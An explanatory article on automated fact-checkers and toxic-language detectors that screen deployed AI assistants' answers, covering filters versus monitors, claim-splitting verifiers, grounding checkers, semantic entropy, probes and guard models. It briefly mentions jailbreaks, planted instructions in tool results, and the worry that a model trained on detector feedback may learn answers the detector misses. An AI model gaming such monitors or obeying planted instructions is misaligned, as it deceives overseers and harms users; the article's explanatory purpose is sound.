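# Automated fact-checkers and toxic-language detectors as monitors of deployed AI assistants

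## What screening an assistant's answers means

An AI assistant is a conversational product that a company offers to the public or its customers, made up of a language model and the software around it. That software usually includes programs that score what the user typed and what the model wrote. Vendors call these programs guardrails, classifiers or moderation models, more or less interchangeably. Some are fact-checkers, which test whether evidence supports the claims in an answer. Others look for toxic language, meaning rude, hateful or threatening text, or for a wider range of harmful content.

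Operators run these detectors because training alone does not settle how a model will behave. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish the safeguards developers build in during training from those they add when the model goes into a product. The added safeguards are meant to prevent misuse and catch malfunctions, including factually wrong answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors around it, and cautions that such safeguards do not work reliably in every context. Testing before release does not remove the need for detectors. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology publication, point out that developers mostly test in controlled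 settings and that a model can behave differently on two runs of the same input.

### One message through a product

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant for the current interest rate. This example is slightly adapted from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the documentation for a tool that compares answers with source documents.

When the message reaches the operator's servers, a first detector scores it before it goes to the model. The detector looks for requests for harmful material and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get the model to break its rules. Blocking a message at this point also saves the cost of running the main model, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI products. The interest-rate question is harmless, so it goes through.

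Next the software searches the bank's files for a relevant document and adds it to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The document lists a rate of 4.5% as of July 2024, but the model writes that the rate is 5%.

A second round of detectors now scores the answer. The sentence is polite, so a toxicity detector has no reason to flag it, but a fact-checker that compares it with the document should. A product that runs only one of these detectors will miss the kind of fault the other is designed to catch. Once the answer passes or the software has dealt with the flag, the text goes to the customer, and the operator may store the exchange with its scores.

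Assistants that can use tools, such as a search engine or a customer database, need more checkpoints. Microsoft offers four in its cloud service for agents: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. The checkpoint on the tool's response is there because a web page or an email can contain planted instructions that the model may follow.

Screening does not guarantee that every answer is checked. When the content filter in Microsoft's service is down or too slow, the service still returns the unfiltered answer, with an error note in the accompanying data. Developers who don't look for that note won't know that the answer wasn't filtered.

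### Filters, monitors and what follows a flag

A filter is a detector whose verdict can block, replace or rewrite an answer before the user sees it. A monitor's verdict goes into a record or to a person, whether or not the answer changes. The same classifier can do either job, depending on how the system uses its verdict. Microsoft, for example, lets customers set a control on a model to "annotate", which attaches the verdict and lets the text through, or to "annotate and block".

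The field uses "monitoring" more loosely than this. Rao and colleagues, who describe the common terminology as still nascent, count any measurement of a system after release. Bengio and colleagues include tools that also intervene to stop things. The narrow sense is worth keeping because it distinguishes monitors from filters, which change what the user reads.

Blocking a flagged answer is the most drastic response. The product still has to show the user something, and Google notes that most popular chatbots show a canned apology. A less drastic option is to rewrite the answer. The correction feature in Microsoft's tool would change the bank assistant's 5% to 4.5% and send the corrected sentence.

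A product can also leave the answer unchanged and warn the reader. Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistant, describes one such warning in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). After testing when Claude might give outdated information, the company added a banner during the 2024 US election that pointed people with voting questions to authoritative sources. The topic of the conversation triggered the banner, so it appeared whether the answer was right or wrong.

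Users usually don't see the remaining responses to a verdict. An operator can log the verdict or send the case to a person. It can also set an alert for when scores on live traffic cross a threshold, a feature Microsoft offers in its control software for agents. In an ordinary chat nobody has time to read an answer before it goes out, so human review nearly always happens afterward, as monitoring. Anthropic combines automated detection with human review, and may warn or close accounts that show a pattern of violations. It also summarises individual exchanges and analyses the summaries together to find abuse that a filter scoring one answer at a time would miss, such as an automated influence campaign.

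When a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation. This measure falls somewhere between blocking answers and retraining the model. The model writes a different answer, so there may be nothing left to block, but its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change.

These mechanisms are hard to tell apart from the outside. Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, replied to a developer who had switched off the content filters but still received an apology and a refusal. Jha said the model itself had probably refused. A user who reads "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" cannot tell whether training or a filter produced it, and neither can a researcher who tests a finished product.

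### Why a check can hold up the text

Most assistants stream their answers, sending words to the screen as the model produces them. An output filter can interrupt this because it has to score text before the user reads it. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes developers can choose between. In the default, synchronous mode, the service holds back each chunk of text until it has finished scanning it. In asynchronous mode, the service sends text immediately and scans it in the background, so users may see inappropriate content before the service detects it and blocks the rest.

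The size of the chunk matters too. The default interval in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is 50 characters, or roughly eight to ten English words. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger blocks of text. F5, a security company, collects the whole reply before scanning any of it. Fact-checking suits streaming worse than toxicity detection does, because a factual claim may depend on a sentence from two paragraphs earlier and checking it can mean fetching evidence, while an insult will often fit inside 50 characters.

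Developers notice the delay that screening causes. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, addresses complaints that text from Microsoft's service arrives slowly and in big chunks. Users reported fixing this by switching the output filter to asynchronous mode, which lets people read text before the filter has finished scoring it.

### Hallucination and toxicity

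*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines hallucination as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated without a reliable basis. That definition covers two faults that a detector has to treat separately. One is a lack of factuality, which is agreement with the world, and the other is a lack of faithfulness, which is agreement with the material the model was meant to rely on, such as documents, instructions or tool results.

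In the bank example, changing 5% to 4.5% makes the answer faithful to a document from July 2024, but not necessarily true. If the bank has changed its rate since then, the corrected answer is false, and the model's original 5% might even have been right. When the correction feature appeared, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft itself promised better consistency with the sources but did not guarantee accuracy. Yet Microsoft's own definition of an ungrounded answer combines "non-factual" with "inaccurate from what was present in the source materials", and a customer could easily mistake the second for the first.

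Toxicity is harder to specify, because each detector defines it differently. Perspective API, a free Google service, scores a comment's likely impact on a conversation, and Google describes its scores as the probability that a comment is toxic, insulting, threatening and so on. Microsoft instead grades hateful content by severity. Its example of low severity is "I hate you! You are so stupid." A calmly worded statement that old people should not be hired counts as medium, and calls for violence against a group count as high. The insult is ruder than the statement about hiring but gets a lower grade, so a filter set to block medium severity and above is designed to let it through.

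Context also matters. While building the commercial guardrail described in *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) suspected that many labels in public training data were based on keywords. They had a large language model reread 48,218 labelled texts covering toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (planted instructions). Its labels differed from the originals in about 21% of cases, with 9,738 texts changing from failing to passing and only 341 changing the other way. The researchers audited only samples of the new labels, so most rest on the model's output alone, but the imbalance suggests that the original labels marked a lot of harmless text as bad.

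### How truth and toxicity came to stand for alignment

Alignment is the degree to which an assistant does what its users and developers have good reason to want, including being honest and avoiding harm. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, wording that shaped early work on assistants. Honesty meant first giving accurate information, but also being calibrated (an assistant claiming 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time) and candid about what the assistant can do and know. Harmlessness meant first not being offensive or discriminatory, but also refusing dangerous requests and taking care with consequential advice.

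Accuracy and offensiveness were thus only the first items on two longer lists. They became standard largely because researchers could measure them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, acknowledges this. Measuring honesty would require comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and the researchers could not read a model's beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead, using the rate of made-up information in tasks with a supplied text and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether answers are true. They added that this captured only a small part of what truthfulness means.

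Harm was similarly difficult to measure. The team first asked human raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how the text would be used. A toxic paragraph can be harmful in a customer chatbot but useful for training a toxicity detector. The team instead asked raters narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrated a protected group, and used Perspective API to score outputs for toxicity automatically.

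The results already showed the proxy measures diverging from what they were meant to measure. InstructGPT improved somewhat on toxicity compared with GPT-3, the model it started from, but did not improve on bias, although both were supposed to indicate harm. When the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT leaned towards true but uninformative answers, which score well on truthfulness but don't help the person asking much. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which Anthropic published a month later, includes the broader worry that such training might align models only "on the surface".

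Fact-checkers and toxicity detectors have this gap too. An assistant can be honest but mistaken, and it can recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine in polite, well-written prose.

### Counting a detector's errors

Most detectors score each answer, and the software flags any answer that scores above a threshold the operator picks. The table shows invented but plausible counts for 1,000 answers, of which 50 are bad.

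| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable answers | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad answers that the detector catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad, here 40 of 78, or about 51%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that the detector wrongly flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. People often confuse the last two. This detector wrongly flags only 4% of acceptable answers, yet nearly half of its flags are mistakes because acceptable answers far outnumber bad ones.

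F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, which is about 0.63 here. It is useful for ranking detectors but doesn't show whether a detector's errors are mostly misses or false alarms. For that reason, Artificial Analysis, which ranked guardrail models by F1 in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA (a supplier of several of the models), also reported recall and the share of safe content allowed through separately. Developers of a medical product may accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, while developers of a creative-writing tool will accept more misses to avoid false alarms. The comparison scored only users' prompts and left the assistant's side of the conversation empty, so its ranking shows little about how well the models screen answers.

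### What a filter leaves unchanged

If the detector in the table acts as a filter and blocks every answer it flags, users receive 922 answers, 10 of them bad. The share of bad answers reaching them falls from 5% to about 1.1%, but they also lose 38 answers that were fine. The model still writes 50 bad answers in every thousand, and all 50 reach users if the filter fails or if the company sells the same model through another product without it.

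If the same detector were used only as a monitor, users would still receive all 50, and the operator would get a list of 78 answers to look into. Anthropic says that when its detection systems flag a problem, its safeguards staff can work with the teams that train Claude, for example by updating the reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The detector's results can therefore affect training, and the model might learn to write better answers or merely answers that the detector doesn't flag.

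Evaluating screening requires measuring both how many bad answers the model produces and how many reach users. A filter can reduce the second number without changing the first. Whether running detectors ever makes an assistant better aligned, or only changes what its users see, is an open question.

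## How an automated fact-checker judges an answer

The fact-checker in the bank example only had to compare one number with one document, but most answers are harder to check. An assistant asked for a biography or a travel tip may write several paragraphs with no source document to check them against, and a single sentence can mix true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FACTSCORE* that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on a whole answer gives little information about its accuracy.

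Their method, FActScore, breaks an answer into small claims and checks each one against a knowledge source. Most later fact-checkers keep that plan and add steps to it. To see the steps at work, suppose a user asks about a lighthouse (an invented one) and the assistant replies:

> Ellen Marsh built the Tarn Head lighthouse in 1871. It was the first lighthouse in the county to run on electricity. It is a lovely place to spend an afternoon, and entry is free on Sundays.

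The first two sentences are true. The claim about Sundays is false, because entry is free only on the first Sunday of each month.

### Splitting the answer into claims

A language model does the splitting, following a prompt with worked examples. FActScore's unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. A splitter might produce six from the lighthouse answer:

1. Ellen Marsh built the Tarn Head lighthouse.
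2. The Tarn Head lighthouse dates from 1871.
3. It was the first lighthouse in the county.
4. It ran on electricity.
5. It is a lovely place to spend an afternoon.
6. Entry is free on Sundays.

The assistant wrote about the first electric lighthouse, but cutting its sentence after "county" left claim 3 as a false statement that the assistant never made.

Splitting an answer into claims has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split until it yields "California exists". SAFE, a 2024 successor to FActScore that searches Google instead of Wikipedia, does produce such claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, list "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place" among its output. Trivial claims are easy to support,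 so they raise an answer's score.

How often splitting fails depends on the splitter and on what counts as a failure. In *FASTFACT*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) judged 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer to be faulty, but they counted repeated and uncheckable claims as well as distorted ones. Newer splitters appear to do much better. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that, of 410 claims, 1 misstated the original answer and 13 needed surrounding context to make sense. *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, and correcting them by hand changed scores by only 0.006 on average. Distortions as bad as the one in claim 3 are probably uncommon now, but a long answer yields dozens of claims, any of which could be distorted.

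### Making each claim stand alone

A verifier that sees only "It ran on electricity" cannot tell what "it" refers to. FActScore left pronouns in place, which did little harm in biographies where the subject was obvious. SAFE adds a second model call for each claim to replace vague references, and a third to check that the claim is relevant to the question. Song and colleagues found that the relevance check also removes good claims. In the example, the second call would put "the Tarn Head lighthouse" into claims 3, 4 and 6. This would make claim 3 easier to search for but would not correct its error.

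Some sentences have two readings, and rewriting them means guessing which one was meant. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, Claimify, uses a model to judge whether readers who had the question and the surrounding text would agree on one reading. Their example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which may mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context doesn't make the meaning clear, Claimify drops the sentence. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with any of the three models they tried. Claimify can also put inferred words in square brackets, so a reviewer can see which parts of a claim did not come from the answer.

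A claim that seems complete can also lead the checker to the wrong evidence if it lacks context. Suppose an assistant writes that John Smith defended government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the checker shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations", it may find that he opposes regulating AI and mark a true sentence as false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test for missing context by adding it and seeing whether the verdict changes.

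However, adding context works against splitting. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of an answer that wrongly places Quentin Tarantino in 1930s cinema. Splitting yields the true claim "He was a director", but adding context turns it into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false. The one mistake then makes every claim that includes the same detail false. The DnDScore method gives the verifier both versions. The verifier judges the short claim and uses the long one only to understand it. A verifier that saw claim 3 next to "the first lighthouse in the county to run on electricity" would have a fair chance of reading the claim as the assistant meant it.

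These choices change the results a lot. Wanner and colleagues scored the same biographies twice with the FActScore verifier and got an average of 33% with bare claims and 46% after adding context.

### Dropping what nobody can check

Some statements, such as "the lighthouse is a lovely place to spend an afternoon", are opinions that no evidence could settle. FActScore and SAFE extract them anyway, and an opinion with no evidence behind it can count against the answer. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only claims about an event or state that outside sources could confirm. It reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to while extracting claims. Three human raters compared its claims with SAFE's and chose VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. Claimify can also trim a sentence to its checkable part, so in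 the lighthouse example it would keep the claim about free Sundays and drop the opinion.

This step has a serious drawback for a deployed assistant, because VeriScore's definition of a checkable claim excludes advice and instructions. The exclusion is reasonable for ranking models on factual writing, but it means that "the maximum daily dose is four tablets" counts as a claim while "take two more tablets now", which is the sentence a user will act on, does not.

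### Finding evidence and judging support

FActScore checks whether a knowledge source that users trust supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in general. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as the source. They state that their definition assumes that support is never debatable, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come close to meeting these conditions, but claims checked through open web search, as in SAFE and VeriScore, often won't.

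VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and gives the verifier up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet. Wan and colleagues found that snippets average about 24 words, and many break off mid-sentence. If the lighthouse's website has the line "Sundays: free entry, first Sunday of the month only" and the snippet ends after "free entry", the verifier will accept the one false claim in the answer. Wan and colleagues' system, FaStFact, downloads the full pages, which average about 7,000 words, and picks out relevant passages with a keyword-ranking formula. Longer evidence also brings in irrelevant text, and *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that it did not reliably improve verdicts.

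Suppose the search finds the full visitors' page and a local history that describes "Marsh's tower of 1871, the county's third lighthouse and its first electric one". The six claims then come out like this:

| Claim | Verdict | Is the verdict fair to the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh built the lighthouse | Supported | Yes |
| It dates from 1871 | Supported | Yes |
| It was the first lighthouse in the county | Unsupported | No, the splitter created the error |
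| It ran on electricity | Supported | Yes |
| It is a lovely place | Dropped | Yes |
| Entry is free on Sundays | Unsupported | Yes |

"Unsupported" is a weaker verdict than "false". Annotators for Song and colleagues judged 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". In that sample, the search results were inconclusive for 15 out of 16 unsupported claims, so a product that told users such claims were wrong would overstate its evidence. FaStFact's verifier has separate labels for "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence". It also has an "unverifiable" label, which removes opinions that the extraction step failed to filter out.

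### From verdicts to a score

FActScore gives an answer the share of its claims that the knowledge source supports:

FActScore of an answer = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's FActScore is the average score over only the prompts it answers. The lighthouse answer has three supported claims out of six, or 50%. Dropping the opinion raises that to three out of five, or 60%. Merging claims 3 and 4, which were wrongly split, then leaves one true claim in their place and raises the score to three out of four, or 75%. So the same three sentences can score from 50% to 75% depending on how the checker extracts claims from them.

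A score of this kind also rewards saying very little. An assistant that wrote only "Ellen Marsh built the Tarn Head lighthouse" would get 100%. SAFE adds a measure of recall to counter this. With S supported claims, N unsupported claims, and K as the number of facts a reader would want, its formulas are:

Precision: P = S / (S + N)

Recall: R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If a reader wants six facts about the lighthouse, K = 6. With S = 3 and N = 2, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5, and F1@K is about 0.55. The one-sentence answer has perfect precision but a recall of one sixth, so its F1@K is about 0.29.

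VeriScore's weak point is K, which it sets to the median number of claims in the answers under test. A model's score therefore depends partly on which other models are in the comparison. Wan and colleagues object to this and point out that an answer is not penalized for making far more than K claims. They replace K with K′, the number of valid claims that human annotators count in the particular answer, and use R = 2 / (1 + e^(γ|S − K′|)), where γ is a scaling constant. Recall now drops when S is either below or above K′. But a person must annotate every answer, which is feasible on a benchmark but not on live traffic.

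All of these scores were designed for ranking models. The verdicts on individual claims are more useful for filtering. Software that deleted the unsupported claims from the lighthouse answer would remove the mistake about Sundays, but also a true statement about electricity. Software that blocked any answer containing an unsupported claim would leave the user with nothing. A monitor would log two flags, one of which would be mistaken.

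### Why checking every claim is slow

To check a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, runs 23 searches, and makes 23 more model calls to judge the claims (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025, *VeriFastScore*). This takes about 100 seconds. Few people would wait that long for a chat reply, so VeriScore could realistically serve only as a monitor.

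Longer answers take more searches and model calls to check. Wang and colleagues ran several systems on answers averaging 465 words. SAFE made 94 searches and 125 model calls per answer, VeriScore made 34 searches and 45 calls, and FaStFact made about 5 page lookups and 23 calls. The 125 calls reported for SAFE looks low, because it matches one call per sentence plus one per claim, which would leave out the calls for revising claims, checking relevance and writing queries. Wan and colleagues' formula includes those calls and gives a total of around 400.

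FaStFact saves effort by extracting claims from many sentences at once and by letting the model judge easy claims from memory. It skips the search if the model gives a definite label and assigns that label a probability above a set threshold. The risk is that models accept claims too readily. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *EAVer* that models judging without search passed between 41% and 97% of the claims that should have failed. A threshold will catch some of these errors, but not those where the model assigns the wrong label a high probability.

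Other designs still search for evidence but organise the checking differently. Rajendhran and colleagues' VeriFastScore uses each sentence unchanged as a search query, then passes all the results to one fine-tuned model, which extracts and judges every claim in a single pass. It is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, or roughly 15 seconds per answer. EAVer groups claims about the same person or thing and searches once per group, and only if the model's confidence about any of the claims is low. Zheng and colleagues counted about 3 searches per answer for EAVer, compared with 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE. ElementCheck judges simple sentences whole and checks the parts separately only when a sentence links many entities or contains unconnected facts. It would probably have judged the sentence about electricity whole, without producing claim 3.

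### Checking against supplied documents only

When an assistant has already retrieved documents, a checker can skip the web search and test only whether those documents support the answer. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, makes a widely used grounding checker of this kind, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). It takes a source text and an answer and returns a score from 0 to 1, where a low score means a likely hallucination. Vectara's product documentation, *Hallucination evaluation*, describes the score as calibrated and suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold.

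HHEM is a trained classifier that detects more than shared vocabulary. Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model*, the page for the open version, gives an example in which the source is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and the answer is "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg". The answer scores only 0.05, even though it uses the same words as the source.

A single score for a whole text can hide an error in one part of it. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, found that HHEM missed many bad summaries because most of their sentences were correct, which kept the score high. Scoring each summary in segments, and flagging it if any segment scored low, caught more of the bad summaries.

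MiniCheck, a small model with 770 million parameters, checks one sentence at a time. It scores the sentence against each document, takes the highest score, and counts the sentence as supported if that score is above 0.5. GPT-4 generated much of its training data by writing documents in which two separate sentences together supported a fact, then rewriting them without one of those sentences. These pairs train the model to detect when a document contains only part of the evidence for a fact.

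*MiniCheck* (2024) also tests whether splitting sentences into atomic facts is worthwhile when the evidence is already available. Splitting doubled the cost of checking with GPT-4 and barely changed its accuracy, though it may still help to find evidence. Relying on the best single document is a limitation, because a sentence that combines facts from two documents can fail even if both facts are right.

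Cloud providers sell similar checks. Microsoft's customers can set the check for medical or general text, and choose a faster mode or a slower one that explains its verdicts. Google has a comparable feature, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*.

Grounding checkers cannot catch mistakes in the documents themselves, such as the bank's outdated interest rate. They also flag true statements that the documents don't mention. Vectara's company blog post *HHEM 2.1* presents as a success the checker's low score of 0.26 for a summary of the film *Boyhood*. The summary named Richard Linklater as director and also credited a second writer, but the source paragraph names nobody. The low score was correct as a measure of faithfulness to the source, even though Linklater did direct the film.

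### Detectors that use no evidence

The easiest place to get information about an answer is the model that wrote it. If an operator asks the model the same question ten times and gets the same answer each time, the model has probably learned a stable answer. If the answers differ, it is more likely to be guessing. Measuring how often the answers agree is called self-consistency.

A simple count goes wrong when the model says the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy fixes this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning. *ShED-HD* (2025) sets out the version that needs only the model's text. The detector samples N answers to a question x and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. The probability of a cluster Cₖ is the share of answers that fall into it:

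p(Cₖ | x) = (number of answers in Cₖ) / N

The semantic entropy is then

H(x) = −Σₖ p(Cₖ | x) log p(Cₖ | x)

Suppose seven of ten samples date the lighthouse to 1871, two to 1874 and one to 1869, in varying wordings. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten gave the same date and about 2.30 if all ten gave different dates. The detector flags the question if the entropy exceeds a threshold.

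Generating the extra answers takes more compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate that needs 41% fewer samples for the same performance. For long answers, some methods turn each claim into its own question, which works only if the claim makes sense on its own.

Activation probes avoid repeated sampling. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict whether a question would have high semantic entropy. The compute-heavy sampling is needed only during training. After that, the probe needs only one answer, and one version can make its prediction before the model has written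 anything.

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark, includes a probe under the same name but trains it on answers labelled correct or hallucinated. A model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it in all ten samples, so its semantic entropy is zero and the method misses the error. A probe trained to predict entropy will miss it too, but one trained on correctness might catch it if the model's hidden states differ when it is wrong. No detector that relies on the model alone can detect a change made after training, such as a new Sunday policy at the lighthouse. Probes also need access to hidden states, which customers of a closed model usually don't have.

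### Time and cost per answer

Vectara reports that HHEM checks a long passage in 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card, while a checker built on GPT-4 takes up to 35 seconds. Zhang and colleagues ran HHEM on a test set of 1,000 answers in 10 minutes, which is also 0.6 seconds per answer. The multi-stage method they compared it with took 11 hours, or about 40 seconds per answer, but it spent much of that time looking up evidence, which HHEM did not have to do. These figures and the others in the table come from different hardware and answers of different lengths, so only the large differences are informative.

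| Method | Evidence | Work per answer | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Web search | 94 searches, at least 125 model calls | Not reported per answer |
| VeriScore | Web search | 23 to 34 searches, 37 to 45 model calls | About 100 seconds |
| VeriFastScore | Web search | One search per sentence, one model call | About 15 seconds |
| FaStFact | Memory, then full web pages | 5 page lookups, 23 model calls | Not reported per answer |
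| HHEM | Supplied documents | One pass of a small classifier | 0.6 seconds |
| MiniCheck | Supplied documents | One pass per sentence and document | $0.24 for 13,000 claims (GPT-4: $107) |
| Semantic entropy | None | Several extra answers, then comparisons between them | Several times the cost of answering |
| Activation probe | None | One small calculation on existing hidden states | Close to nothing |

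Only HHEM, MiniCheck and the probes are fast enough to check a chat reply before it is sent without annoying the user with the delay. An operator who wants a filter is therefore likely to use a detector that relies only on the supplied documents or the model itself, while the methods that search the web run afterwards, as monitors.

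## How a toxic-language detector scores an answer

Unlike fact-checkers, which compare an answer with evidence, toxic-language detectors rely on labelled examples, a written policy, or both. Since 2017, developers have built them in four main ways, which differ in how much information the detector has about each answer.

Suppose a student reading an old novel asks an assistant what a word in it means. The word is an ethnic slur, written here as S—, and the assistant replies:

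> "S—" is an insulting name for Irish immigrants. The neighbour uses it to show his contempt for the family next door, and most readers today find it offensive.

This is a good answer, but it contains a slur, which is usually a strong sign of abuse.

### Scoring one comment at a time

Google's Perspective API, designed for online comment sections, takes the text of one comment and returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, with separate scores for kinds of abuse such as profanity and attacks on identity. It dates from 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it.

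*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that processes text byte by byte instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary, which helps it handle misspellings, emojis and disguised words. Its training data included 38 million records drawn from comments sent to the service and translated into several languages. Human annotators had labelled the comments for toxicity. Detoxify, a free open-source alternative, is a similar classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions.

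A scorer of this kind would receive the assistant's answer without the student's question. It could use the quotation marks and the words "is an insulting name", but nothing in its input would show that the student had asked for a definition. Most slurs in its training comments were probably used abusively, so it might well give the answer a high toxicity score.

### Fixed lists of categories

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which also takes a piece of text but returns eight scores. There is one each for sexual content, sexual content involving minors, hate, hateful threats, violence, graphic violence, self-harm and harassment.

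Annotators labeled public text and samples of real traffic using OpenAI's written definitions. Bad examples were hard to find, since only 0.017% of sampled user prompts contained hateful threats. The team therefore used active learning, in which people label texts that the current model scores highly or classifies with low confidence. About 40% of the texts chosen this way had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random.

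OpenAI's definitions exempt hate speech that someone quotes to comment on it, so an annotator following them should have accepted the answer about the novel. But the endpoint learns this exemption only from labelled examples, and it may learn a cruder rule instead. Markov and colleagues found that their models could classify the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. They added synthetic examples, which reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. A customer whose assistant explains slurs can ignore the hate score or change its threshold, but cannot change OpenAI's definition of hate speech.

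### Guard models that read the question too

Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023) is a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its input consists of a policy with numbered categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any violated categories. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under the criminal planning category.

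Meta's in-house red team, which normally probes models for weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. During training, the researchers sometimes deleted the violated category from the policy in the model's input and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply only the rules it was given, so operators could later substitute their own.

Later guard models are similar, but their labels and outputs vary:

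- *ShieldGemma* (2024), from Google, trains on mostly synthetic text, with each label decided by a majority of three human raters. It answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates a stated rule.
- IBM's model, described by Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, also answers "Yes" or "No". It can check whether supplied documents support an answer as well as whether the answer is harmful, depending on which risk definition the operator inserts.
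- *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained on 1.19 million examples, which people and several of Alibaba's Qwen models labelled. It has a third label, "controversial", for texts on which a strict and a lenient version of the classifier disagreed.
- WildGuard gives a verdict without a probability, according to *ShieldGemma*.

A guard model can take into account that the student asked for a definition, but whether this helps depends on the policy. Llama Guard's default policy lists statements that "contain slurs" against people because of characteristics such as national origin, which could cover the answer if read literally. ShieldGemma's policy bans content that targets people's identity and gives racial slurs as an example. The answer doesn't target anyone, so it is more likely to pass under ShieldGemma's policy.

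### From two words to a score and a decision

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. A guard model's score comes from the probabilities of the two possible verdicts at the start of its reply:

score = P("unsafe") / (P("unsafe") + P("safe"))

Suppose that, for the answer about the novel, the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.56 and "safe" 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24), or 0.70.

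ShieldGemma uses "Yes" and "No" and adds two adjustable settings, T and α:

score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

With T = 1 and α = 0, the values Google used in its tests, this is the same simple ratio. Raising either setting pulls the score towards 0.5. In the example, raising only T to 2 would lower the score from 0.70 to about 0.60, and raising only α to 0.1 would lower it to 0.66. A model may also split its probability between variants such as "Yes" and "yes", so Padhi and colleagues add up all the variants among the 20 most likely tokens before taking the ratio.

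A score of 0.70 shows how strongly the model favours one verdict over the other. It doesn't mean that 70% of answers with that score are bad, unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes.

The software flags the student's answer at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. A detector with several categories can have a threshold for each, or use the highest category score as the score for the whole text, as Inan and colleagues did in their comparisons. Salesforce gives its business customers both the category scores and a yes-or-no flag with each generated text. The company warns that a text with a negative flag may still contain toxicity that its model did not detect.

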